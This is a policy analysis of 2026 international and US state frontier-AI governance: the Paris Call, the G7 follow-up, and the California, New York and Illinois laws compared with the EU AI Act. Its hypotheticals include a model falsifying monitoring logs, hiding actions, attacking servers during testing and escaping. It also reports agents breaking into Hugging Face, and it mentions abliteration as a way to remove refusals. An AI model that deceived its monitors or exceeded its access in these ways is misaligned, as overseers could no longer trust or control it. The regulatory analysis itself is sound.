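The call may also influence the companies directly. Anthropic's chief executive asked the Security Council for common testing standards, so his company would find it awkward to refuse any that governments produce. But six days after that session, the companies signed the White House accord, which suits them much better. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that no public authority receives the reports from the accord's audits. A company can now say that it has accepted independent audits without giving the 21 countries anything.

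Governments have usually had to ask for less to get the US to sign AI statements. In February 2026, representatives of 86 countries, including the US and China, backed a statement in New Delhi on "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI. It contained no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. The leaders behind the September call chose a stronger text, but did not get the support of the governments whose consent they most needed.

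Britain is trying to avoid that choice with its G20 plan. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Security Council that AI's makers were saying preventing disaster could not be left to them, and that "they are right". He promised to put AI at the centre of the British presidency and to seek a single set of global standards. All six absentees belong to the G20, so it is the right group to ask. But it works by consensus, so the US would have to agree in 2027 to something it rejected in September 2026. Britain might get agreement on sharing information about incidents or on a common list of tests, but a compulsory test looks out of reach unless the American position changes.

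### The Commission's call to "pace the frontier"

Ursula von der Leyen signed the call five days after her State of the Union address, which had a different emphasis. In the address, on 16 September, she said that Europe should help to "pace the frontier", which means slowing the development of the most capable models so that safety work can keep up. She was especially worried about models that improve themselves. She argued that the heads of the leading companies wanted to slow down on these, and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too" (quoted in Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*).

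The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists her plan to bring the main laboratories together and discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts". This would let the companies set the pace. She also promised to work with Canada, Britain and others on model evaluation, verification and early warning.

Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that the speech copied Amodei's language "almost wholesale". The complaint has some merit, because two weeks earlier Google DeepMind and Anthropic had argued for industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). But von der Leyen had few other ways to slow AI development, because the Commission can't order a Californian company to stop training a model.

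Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thought the speech lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. Von der Leyen endorsed independent evaluation within the week by signing the call. The Commission could now propose making such evaluation compulsory, though her signature doesn't oblige it to.

In the same speech she said that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to draw "the greatest value from it". A year earlier she had presented European AI as essential to the continent's independence. Using other people's models is much cheaper, but it makes continued access more valuable and a quarrel with their makers more damaging. Nicole Lemke of the Berlin think tank interface cautioned that Europe would still need enough technical expertise of its own. Without engineers who understand frontier models, Europe also can't evaluate them.

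### Divisions among European governments

Only eight of the EU's 27 governments signed at launch. Italy, Poland and Sweden did not, and Sweden was the only Nordic country missing. Von der Leyen's signature commits the Commission but not the other 19 governments.

These numbers would matter if the Commission proposed a compulsory test. An amendment to the AI Act needs approval from the European Parliament and, normally, from at least 15 member states with 65 percent of the EU's population. The eight signatories have about 38 percent. If all eight voted for a stricter rule, they would still need at least seven more governments to pass it. But they could block a weaker one, because four states with more than 35 percent of the population are enough to stop a law.

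A signature is an imperfect guide to how a government would vote. Hungary did not sign, yet it has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, a much more intrusive check than anything in the call. The Netherlands signed, and its international AI strategy, as NL Digital Government summarises it, says that international agreements are needed to manage AI's risks, but it lists competitiveness and less dependence on other countries ahead of safe use among its objectives. Even Norway has doubts. In October, while its government was working on a new AI safety strategy, *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reported worries about how much to regulate and about falling even further behind.

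France gives higher priority to industry and access to models. Macron had asked Washington for access to frontier models in June, and on 2 December his office published the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). The same day, it announced a public-private programme for European research on sovereign AI, meaning AI that Europe controls itself. Compulsory testing might one day apply to Mistral, which is based in France. Norway has no frontier developer, so strict testing would have few drawbacks for it beyond delayed access to foreign models.

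In Dublin in November, EU leaders talked with Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned for years that people may lose control of AI. They discussed how Europe could build an AI industry and still make sure that companies develop the technology responsibly, according to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026).

The two aims are compatible up to a point. Europe needs engineers and computing power both to build models and to test them, and a hospital in Madrid will buy AI more readily if an independent body has examined it. The aims conflict when a government has to decide who must be tested and how long a launch should wait for the test. Støre asked for mandatory tests, von der Leyen offered to support the industry's own efforts, and Macron asked for access, so an American official can respond to whichever is easiest.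 Kratsios did roughly that in New York when he offered allies a share of the benefits but refused them a new institution.

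## From Evian to the Paris Call: what the G7 follow-up produced

Macron left the Evian summit in June expecting wider access to American models and a platform on which democracies would set common standards for them. Ministers were to finish work on the platform in September, but nobody had announced one by early December. The follow-up instead produced an access scheme that apparently never began, a one-page American draft, a statement by the French chair of a ministers' meeting, and a declaration that the US government did not sign.

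### The trusted partners scheme

During the summit, the American export order still barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. The G7 discussed a way around it that would let "trusted partners" outside the US use advanced American models. These partners, which could be countries or companies, would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to a Reuters report carried by techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

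Whether countries or individual organisations qualified would greatly affect who got access. If France qualified as a country, a regional hospital in Lyon might get access automatically. If each organisation had to qualify separately, a large bank with lawyers in Washington would probably get access long before the hospital did. The governments do not appear to have published any criteria.

They also did not publish what a partner would have to do in return. The conditions might have resembled ENISA's later terms for Mythos, which allow only defensive use. A scheme aimed at China would presumably also have required partners to keep the models away from Chinese companies.

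The most urgent reason for the scheme disappeared on 30 June, when the Commerce Department lifted the order. There is no public sign that anyone set up the scheme afterwards. Anthropic and the US government kept agreeing case by case on which foreign partners could have Mythos. This arrangement resembles the scheme but has no published rules, so a European bank that wants the model has no set criteria to meet and no formal refusal it could appeal.

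### The American offer to the EU

On 25 June, while Fable was still switched off, Bloomberg reported that the US had offered the EU a partnership on AI. Delo.ua's *США запропонували Євросоюзу створити альянс у сфері ШІ для боротьби проти Китаю*, a Ukrainian summary of the report, describes the offer as part of an American plan for an alliance to protect chip supplies in the competition with China. The one-page draft had few details. It stated that AI should develop on the basis of security and fair competition, from mining minerals to making chips, and that the two sides intended to work together in three areas.

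Some European governments feared that the US would use the partnership to promote only its own technology, and the aims of the American AI Action Plan gave them some reason to. But the US also had a reasonable case, since the EU cannot make advanced AI chips without foreign suppliers and had already joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance. If both sides kept China from obtaining sensitive equipment, the US government would have less reason to treat a European user as a security risk.

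Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, confirmed that she had held talks in Washington about the restrictions on access. Neither side appears to have announced a signed partnership since. Fable became available again in Europe on 1 July, but this followed Anthropic's agreement with the Commerce Department, and there is no evidence that the EU gave anything in return for access.

The reported terms would not have helped the AI Office examine a model. They also did not require the EU to weaken the AI Act, although American officials could have used the phrase "fair competition" against European rules they consider discriminatory.

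### Canada's "technology stability board"

Canada wanted an international body to evaluate the models themselves. On 22 September, the day the call by 21 countries became public, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would do this before models were released. He had also raised AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday, according to CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney himself had said the week before that a body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense, a comparison that in June only an OpenAI official had attributed to him.

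Solomon's description doesn't fit the comparison with the Financial Stability Board very well, because that board doesn't examine banks itself. A board that evaluated models before release would need engineers, secure computers and developers' cooperation, so it would be closer to an international version of CAISI.

He did not say whether a bad evaluation could delay a launch, who would pay, or which governments supported the idea. His talks with counterparts about an organisation also do not show that they agreed to create one. The next day, Kratsios, speaking for the US at the UN Security Council, rejected any new global governance structure.

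Canada made progress more quickly with Britain, renewing an agreement between the two countries on 13 October. Under the agreement, described in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), their AI institutes share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier models and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The institutes can do this without Washington's approval, but they still need companies to give them access.

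### The ministers' meeting of 20 October

The G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October, with France in the chair and the US taking part. They discussed AI security and the protection of minors, and France issued a chair's statement on AI security. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026) summarises the statement in detail from the Japanese government's provisional translation.

The statement covers malicious use of frontier models for cyberattacks and for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, as well as unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The ministers discussed how providers could find and reduce such risks at every stage, including before a model goes on the market. They also saw a need for G7 members to coordinate how they understand risks and share information about incidents.

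France pointed to existing bodies for the practical work: national institutes, the international network of public testing bodies, the OECD and the standards organisations. Developers and independent experts would take part voluntarily. One existing tool is the voluntary questionnaire under the Hiroshima code. 春夏冬 reports that 31 organisations had answered the new version by October, up from 19 in the first round. The answers make companies easier to compare, but nobody outside the companies has to check them.

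The follow-up raised the option of a dedicated high-level group but created no new body. The G7 handles AI security in four separate places: a working group of digital officials, one of cybersecurity agencies, a group of cyber experts from finance ministries and financial supervisors, and a cyber group under the foreign ministers. Suppose testers find that Heron, the imaginary Californian model, can break into payment systems. The cybersecurity agencies might discuss the finding on Tuesday and the financial supervisors on Friday, with neither group knowing what the other had decided. A high-level group could bring them together the same day.

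This would be useful, but it is much less than a platform for standards or Solomon's board. The group would coordinate officials, but it would not test Heron or instruct its developer. It was also only one of several measures members could consider. The US takes over the presidency in 2027, so if France doesn't get the group created by then, Washington will largely decide whether to pursue it.

At the meeting, France proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks that young people face online. The ministers plan to discuss its launch.

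### Why France issued a chair's statement

Every G7 member must accept the wording of a ministerial declaration, so any one of them can block a sentence. The declaration of May 2026 begins "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers". In a chair's statement, the presidency reports the discussion on its own responsibility. Other members can usually comment on a draft, but they don't adopt the final text.

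Neither kind of text is law, but in a later argument European officials can remind American officials of a sentence that their own minister adopted in May. If the Europeans quote the October statement instead, an American official can answer that the words were France's.

Some of the October wording is cautious. It attributes the recognition that the risks of frontier models are inherently global to the French presidency, and says only that members "could" consider ways to coordinate better.

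No government has publicly said that the Americans blocked a joint declaration, though some evidence fits that explanation. Kratsios had rejected new global structures four weeks earlier, and the chair's statement relies on voluntary cooperation and existing bodies, as it might if the chair wanted to keep the US involved. But the May declaration had taken months to negotiate, and CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) still called the result limited. For a short online follow-up, a chair's statement was the easier choice even without an American objection.

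The US was also willing to adopt other joint texts. In May its representative had accepted language on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons (translation by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications). In November the American secretary of state joined a long declaration on Ukraine, Iran and other crises (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris*, 2026). American reluctance probably explains why the high-level group remained an option, but it explains the form of the statement less well.

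### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety in Paris with about 50 participants, many of whom joined by video. It was not a G7 meeting, and Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) described the initiative as separate from other work under way. That evening the Élysée published the resulting text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government calls the Paris Declaration.

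The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories, and was open to others. By the next day Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, but the list published by the Government of the Netherlands omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI. Nobody seems to have explained the omission, which may have been clerical.

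| Signatories on the Dutch list of 10 November | |
|---|---|
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| American companies | Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Other companies | Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Mistral, Synthesia |

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google's absence is surprising because Hassabis campaigned for testing standards in the summer, though he wanted an American body to write them first, which may partly explain it.

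Macron announced on X that he had obtained commitments from everyone ("de tous") on independent evaluation, incident alerts and the responsibility of developers. He overstated the agreement, given that Bessent was among the participants.

Four of the seven G7 countries signed, compared with two for the Nordic initiative in September. France, Britain and Japan had all stayed out of the September call, so Macron did bring in more large economies. But Germany and the European Commission, which had signed in September, were not on the Dutch list. The Commission has the strongest legal powers over American developers, so the promises lack the party best able to enforce rules on them.

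### What the signatories promise

Governments, researchers and companies commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, "building on existing frameworks". It would cover misuse and loss of control. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, which could include test methods and results. If they do this, an official could compare Heron's cyber-offence results with a rival's without first working out what each company had measured.

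In the strongest sentence on oversight, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" set or recognised by competent national authorities. Those authorities would supervise compliance throughout a model's life, with independent evaluation by third parties. For a company in a country with such standards, this is mainly a promise to obey the law. OpenAI and Anthropic have made the same commitment, but the US federal government doesn't yet have binding standards for frontier models.

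The separate paragraph for developers is weaker. Under it, developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already hires its own testers can keep doing that. If Heron's developer refused an evaluator, it would surely cite this paragraph, and its critics would cite the one on strict compliance.

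The developers' promise on shutdowns goes further than anything in the June or October texts. They commit to mechanisms that can restrict, pause or stop a model's operations within their control, "including during training and internal use". This covers the period before launch, where the AI Act is weakest. If Heron started attacking outside servers during a test in January, before anyone in Europe had bought it, its developer would already have promised to be able to stop it.

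It would not have promised to stop Heron at any particular point. Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and the French think tank CeSIA complained that the text was too weak. The complaint is fair, because an off switch is of limited use if the company can decide whether a situation is serious enough to use it.

The words "within their control" also exclude copies of a model that other people run after its developer has published the weights. Someone with such a copy can use a technique called abliteration to remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Developers only "acknowledge" this risk and the benefits of open models. Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face all depend on open models to some extent, so Macron might have lost several signatures if he had asked for a stronger promise.

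The signatories call rapid alert systems for incidents "essential" but don't commit to building one. They recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing information about serious cases and early warning signs, and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Even under the Call, Heron's developer would not have to report the January escape to Canada. Governments make a firmer promise to give whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation.

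Governments also recognise that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. This revives a subject the EU set aside when the Commission dropped its proposed AI liability law. Compensation might matter more than a shared test format to a hospital that Heron's agents had attacked from California. But the signatories don't say who should pay, or in which country the hospital could sue.

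None of this is binding under international law, and the signatories set no deadlines, inspections or penalties. A broken promise could embarrass a company and might help a regulator or plaintiff argue that it had misled the public. The published copies also differ. Canada's, first posted about an hour before the French one, lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The French and Dutch copies add "verification", which suggests that somebody added the word very late.

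### The June, October and November texts compared

| Subject | June, at Evian | October chair's statement | November, Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Macron said democracies would set them jointly; the leaders' text has none | Use the work of existing institutes and standards bodies | A common evaluation framework, building on existing ones |
| Outside evaluation | None for frontier models | Independent experts help voluntarily | A general commitment, which developers qualify with "as appropriate" |
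| Incidents | The finance cyber group shares more information "as appropriate" | G7 members need a coordinated approach | Rapid alerts are "essential"; signatories will explore a mechanism |
| New body | Macron's platform | A high-level group, as an option | None |
| Access to American models | Leaders discussed trusted partners | No promise reported | No promise |
| US government | Adopted the leaders' text | Attended | Took part but did not sign |

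The texts improved on evaluation. The leaders' paragraph in June dealt with the financial sector and cybersecurity. By November, governments and four American companies had agreed to work on tests for loss of control. The French presidency's own account in October included the idea that frontier risks are inherently global, and nine governments later signed a text that included it too.

The Paris Call made less progress on incidents than its wider scope suggests. It covers more kinds of incident than the June text and includes companies as well as governments. But the June request was addressed to a named group that already meets, while the November signatories gave nobody a task and left open whether a new mechanism was needed.

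Macron's platform lost most of its substance. Evaluation standards remain only as a framework to be developed, with no forum to write them and no deadline. The promise of access is also gone. The Paris signatories want AI to be "widely available to all", which is too broad to give a bank in Milan, for example, any claim to Mythos.

The US government became less involved as the language on oversight grew stronger. Trump adopted the June text, which contained almost no demands on the companies. His administration attended the October meeting, where France alone was responsible for the wording, but did not sign the November text, leaving that to the companies. This doesn't prove that the US became less involved because of the stronger wording, since Macron's meeting was outside the G7 and the US may have had other reasons not to sign.

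### Access to the models and oversight of the companies

Most of the cooperation that followed Evian was about access and security. The trusted partners scheme would have let allies use American models, the partnership offered to the EU concerned the supply of chips, and the high-level group would have connected officials in an emergency. All three could make a European hospital safer from attack, but none would have given Europeans a say in how a developer tests its models or when it releases them.

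The two kinds of cooperation can conflict. Governments that depend on Washington's goodwill for access have a reason to be careful about fining an American company. There is no evidence that the AI Office has held back for this reason, and its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that it has not. But a formal list of trusted partners would have made it easier for Washington to apply pressure, because it could have removed a country from the list.

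Access can also help with oversight. Suppose engineers at ENISA are using Mythos to look for flaws in a power grid's software and notice that the model hides some of what it does. They can't make Anthropic fix this, but if the terms of access let them share what they saw, they could alert the AI Office, which could then ask Anthropic about it under Article 91.

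## One developer under European and American rules

The US government stayed out of the Paris Call, but three American states have passed binding laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although SB 315's most demanding duty, a yearly independent audit, begins in 2028. A large developer in San Francisco that sells in Europe therefore has to satisfy officials in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, while the US federal government tests its models only with the developer's consent.

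### Which models the state laws cover

Heron, the imaginary Californian model, would fall under none of the three state laws. Its training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, over the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the states regulate only models trained with more than 10^26. A successor, Heron 2, with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, would need 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it would fall under all three. The states also count the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run.

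Only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 when Illinois passed its law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The difference between the thresholds matters most for models slightly behind the frontier, which the EU covers but the states do not.

Most of the state duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers of frontier models must still report incidents and publish basic facts about a new model, but the main fines apply only to the large ones. This partly addresses Vance's objection that safety rules protect big companies from small rivals. The AI Act's safety duties have no revenue threshold.

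The state laws also apply to foreign developers, much as the AI Act does. Crowell & Moring reads them as covering any developer whose models people in the state can use. If Mistral grew large enough and offered a model above the threshold in New York, it would have to file reports with the state.

### What Washington asks for

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for classified tests of models' hacking ability. The National Security Agency uses these tests to decide which models the order covers. Developers who want to take part can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies, and can help choose the trusted partners who get early access to the model.

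A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was bad at hacking would not be covered. CAISI's separate agreements with developers fill some of this gap because it also tests for biological and chemical weapons risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) reported that the White House does not plan to publish the framework for these voluntary reviews. Sam Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model. He said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it."

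The administration does not call any of this oversight. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House warned that government overreach of that kind would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". By contrast, Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* objected that a planned group to consider the options reportedly had members only from government and industry, leaving out independent researchers and state regulators. The research institute also wanted monitoring after release, which CAISI had called crucial.

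### What the three states require

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside assessors. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined, so the kind of promise companies made voluntarily in Seoul is now enforceable.

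When it launches a model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It can include this information in the technical document that companies usually release with a new model.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. New York and Illinois have the same rule. It applies even before a model is released, so if engineers used Heron 2 to write code for six months before launch, the California office could receive two summaries about it while lawyers in Brussels still disagreed about whether the Act applied.

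New York copied most of this after a struggle. Its original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An early version also required outside evaluation, but opponents got that requirement removed. The governor signed the law in December 2025 and a softer amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

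The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office inside the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large developers pay for the office, which can add reporting requirements without a new law. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement there. The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the office does not judge the model as a licensing authority would. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

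Illinois has a similar registration rule and goes further than the others on audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to check whether it complied with the law's framework and transparency rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditors can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require them to read the documents on its premises and may forbid them to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

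The law firm Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audits to those under the EU's Digital Services Act. The AI Act has no equivalent. But the Illinois auditor does not have to test the model, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

| | EU (AI Act and Code) | US federal order | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models presumed risky above 10^25 operations, or designated | Developers who volunteer models with advanced hacking ability | Developers above 10^26; most duties need revenue over $500 million | As California | As California |
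| Published framework | Sent to the AI Office; public summary where needed | None | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Outside evaluation | Under the Code, with exceptions | Voluntary government tests | Optional, but must disclose | Optional, but must disclose | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code | None | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As New York |
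| Power to stop a release | None in advance; can restrict or withdraw a model | None in the order; Commerce used export controls in June | None | None based on safety | None based on safety |

The state penalties are tiny compared with the EU's. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover takes in a million dollars in under half an hour. A state fine would hurt mainly because the attorney general has to sue for it in public.

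### Can Washington override the states?

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on such laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That December Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with laws he considered burdensome. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would override existing and future state laws.

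An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to win in court. Only Congress can replace the state laws with a national one. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The case for a single federal law is reasonable, because a frontier model is the same product in Chicago and Los Angeles, and the National Security Agency can judge a hacking tool better than Illinois's emergency management agency can. But the complaint about a patchwork of laws is weaker here than elsewhere in AI policy. The three legislatures used nearly identical definitions, often word for word, so a developer can write one framework for all of them. The main extra work comes from the Illinois audit. The June order also offers little to replace the three laws, because it creates no duty to report or publish anything.

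Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

A bill could build on the draft "Great American AI Act", which a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released in 2026. According to DLA Piper (2026), it would have the federal government license and supervise private organisations that audit large frontier developers. Virginia is studying the same idea. The parties could plausibly strike a bargain in which Republicans get one national rule and Democrats get compulsory audits. But it could easily fail, since Trump has so far preferred auditors whom companies hire under a voluntary accord.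 The state laws stay in force unless Congress acts or a court intervenes.

### A breach discovered on a Monday

Suppose that at noon on Monday 5 April 2027, Heron 2's developer discovers that intruders have copied the model's weights. Nobody has been hurt.

The Code of Practice gives the developer five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights. Counting calendar days, the first report is due on Saturday 10 April. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

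The developer does not have to file an incident report with California, New York or Illinois, whose laws count unauthorised access to a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. This is a strange gap, because a stolen frontier model could be used against hospitals for years, and warning them is most useful before the first attack.

On Wednesday at noon the developer learns that the thieves have used Heron 2 to attack a hospital in Lyon and that a patient has been injured. The state laws do not require the injury to happen in America, so all three now apply.

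| What the developer knows | EU Code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: weights stolen, nobody hurt | Saturday 10 April | No report | No report |
| Wednesday: a patient seriously injured | Thursday 22 April for the injury | Thursday 22 April | Saturday 10 April, noon |
| Wednesday: more deaths or serious injuries imminent | No separate 24-hour rule | Thursday 8 April, noon, to a suitable authority | Thursday 8 April, noon, to a suitable authority |

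If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the company would have to report it under the Code within two days, by Friday 9 April. It would have ten days to report a death. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a developer that investigates slowly reports later. New York and Illinois allow less of this delay, because their 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

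The states' 24-hour rule covers emergencies, but it too applies only after a critical safety incident, so on Monday it would not have required the developer to warn anyone, however likely an attack was.

In a different case, the states could learn more than Brussels. Suppose engineers discover on the same Monday that Heron 2 has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it. Nothing has been stolen and nobody is hurt. Under the state laws, deception that undermines a developer's controls is a reportable incident if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Reports would be due in New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday and in California by 20 April. The AI Act's incident deadlines would not apply, because its definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, but the developer would probably have to revise its model report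 for the AI Office.

The escapes of summer 2026 fit these definitions badly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, no injuries were reported, so SB 53 would probably have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

### Virkkunen's claim that the two sides are converging

In September 2026, Henna Virkkunen told Axios at a G20 meeting in North Carolina that the US was arriving at protections similar to Europe's. "In Europe, we have regulation in advance," she said, whereas US rules often came through court cases (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). She also pointed to hundreds of state laws.

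Her hosts argued the opposite. Michael Kratsios had just launched the Carolina Principles, which urge G20 governments not to create new AI rules or regulators, and said policymakers should not treat every new technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem". Elon Musk told the meeting that new things should be "default legal", and that in the EU the reverse was generally true.

Stan tested Virkkunen's claim against that week's news. The Commission had designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act and sent questions to AI providers. In America, Meta had settled with 51 attorneys general and agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day. The settlement is good evidence that American courts can produce strict rules for technology companies, but it has little to do with whether a model can help someone attack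 a hospital.

The state laws support her better, though they regulate in advance, like the AI Act, and so do not fit her description of a country that regulates through lawsuits. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine frameworks, including New York's law, five other state bills, and the safety chapter of the EU's Code. All nine require a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risk, and some public disclosure. CSIS also found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones close to existing company practice had become law.

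The same comparison shows where she goes too far. The EU covers more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. The state laws address catastrophes, which they define as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No American authority can withdraw a frontier model because its developer failed a safety duty under these laws.

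Lawsuits can produce strict remedies, but usually after someone has been harmed. California, for instance, sued OpenAI four months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Kratsios would add that the federal government is trying to get rid of the state laws Virkkunen relies on. She is right about what a large developer has to do in practice, but she treats an issue Americans are still fighting over as settled.

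Kratsios's position has its own difficulty, because his government created a new testing process for frontier models in June and used it on Astra. He can still argue that existing law already punishes hacking and fraud and that regulators tend to misjudge new technology. Daily Herald quotes Daniel Didech, a sponsor of the Illinois law, as saying that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel "by building safeguards". In that sense Washington has been doing the same with its testing process, though with fewer published rules.

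### Where the duties overlap and where they conflict

A developer can reuse much of its work to comply with both European and American rules. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers both California's law and the EU Code, CIO Dive reported. When Heron 2 launches, its developer can use one set of test results for both the summary it publishes for the states and the full model report it sends to the AI Office. The same security measures protect the weights under both sets of rules.

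Most of the differences add work for the developer without creating a conflict. For example, it has to study manipulation under EU rules and will need an auditor under Illinois rules, and it can do both.

Secrecy can bring the two sets of rules into conflict. The federal tests of hacking ability are classified, and the government may share the results with the developer. If those results show that Heron 2 can break into power grids, that finding belongs in the developer's European risk assessment, but the developer could commit a crime by sending the classified details to Brussels. It could run its own unclassified tests and report those, but they would help only if they found the same thing, and the AI Office might never know that a better test existed.

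The developer also takes a legal risk if its European and American statements conflict, because state law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it told the AI Office in confidence that it had briefly lost control of Heron 2, while assuring Americans that its controls had worked, a state attorney general who obtained the European report could use it in court. The developer can avoid this risk by giving everyone the same account, but it may then disclose as little as possible.

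### What mutual recognition would need

Under mutual recognition, Heron 2's developer could satisfy one authority with a test or report made for another. OpenAI proposed a one-sided version in its August 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*. It asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The US government was attacking the European rules at the time.

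The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced that February, would have gone further. A developer that agreed to be bound by EU safety requirements would have met the bill's conditions for protection from liability for many serious harms. Recognizing EU rules on those terms would have served the public poorly, because it would have rewarded a company for agreeing to rules without any check that it followed them.

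The state laws that passed allow only federal rules to replace their own. If the federal government adopted incident rules at least as strict as California's or New York's, those states could let a developer follow the federal rules instead. Illinois would also require an equivalent federal audit. Under these clauses, none of the three states can accept a report to the AI Office instead. The clauses would still be a useful model for a transatlantic agreement, because a developer that chooses the substitute rules and then breaks them also breaks state law.

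Mutual recognition can be slow even when both sides start with experienced inspectors and written manufacturing standards, as they did for medicines. The EU and the US first agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but the arrangement did not work until they renegotiated it in 2017. American officials then had to assess the inspectorate of each EU country, which they finished for human medicines in 2019.

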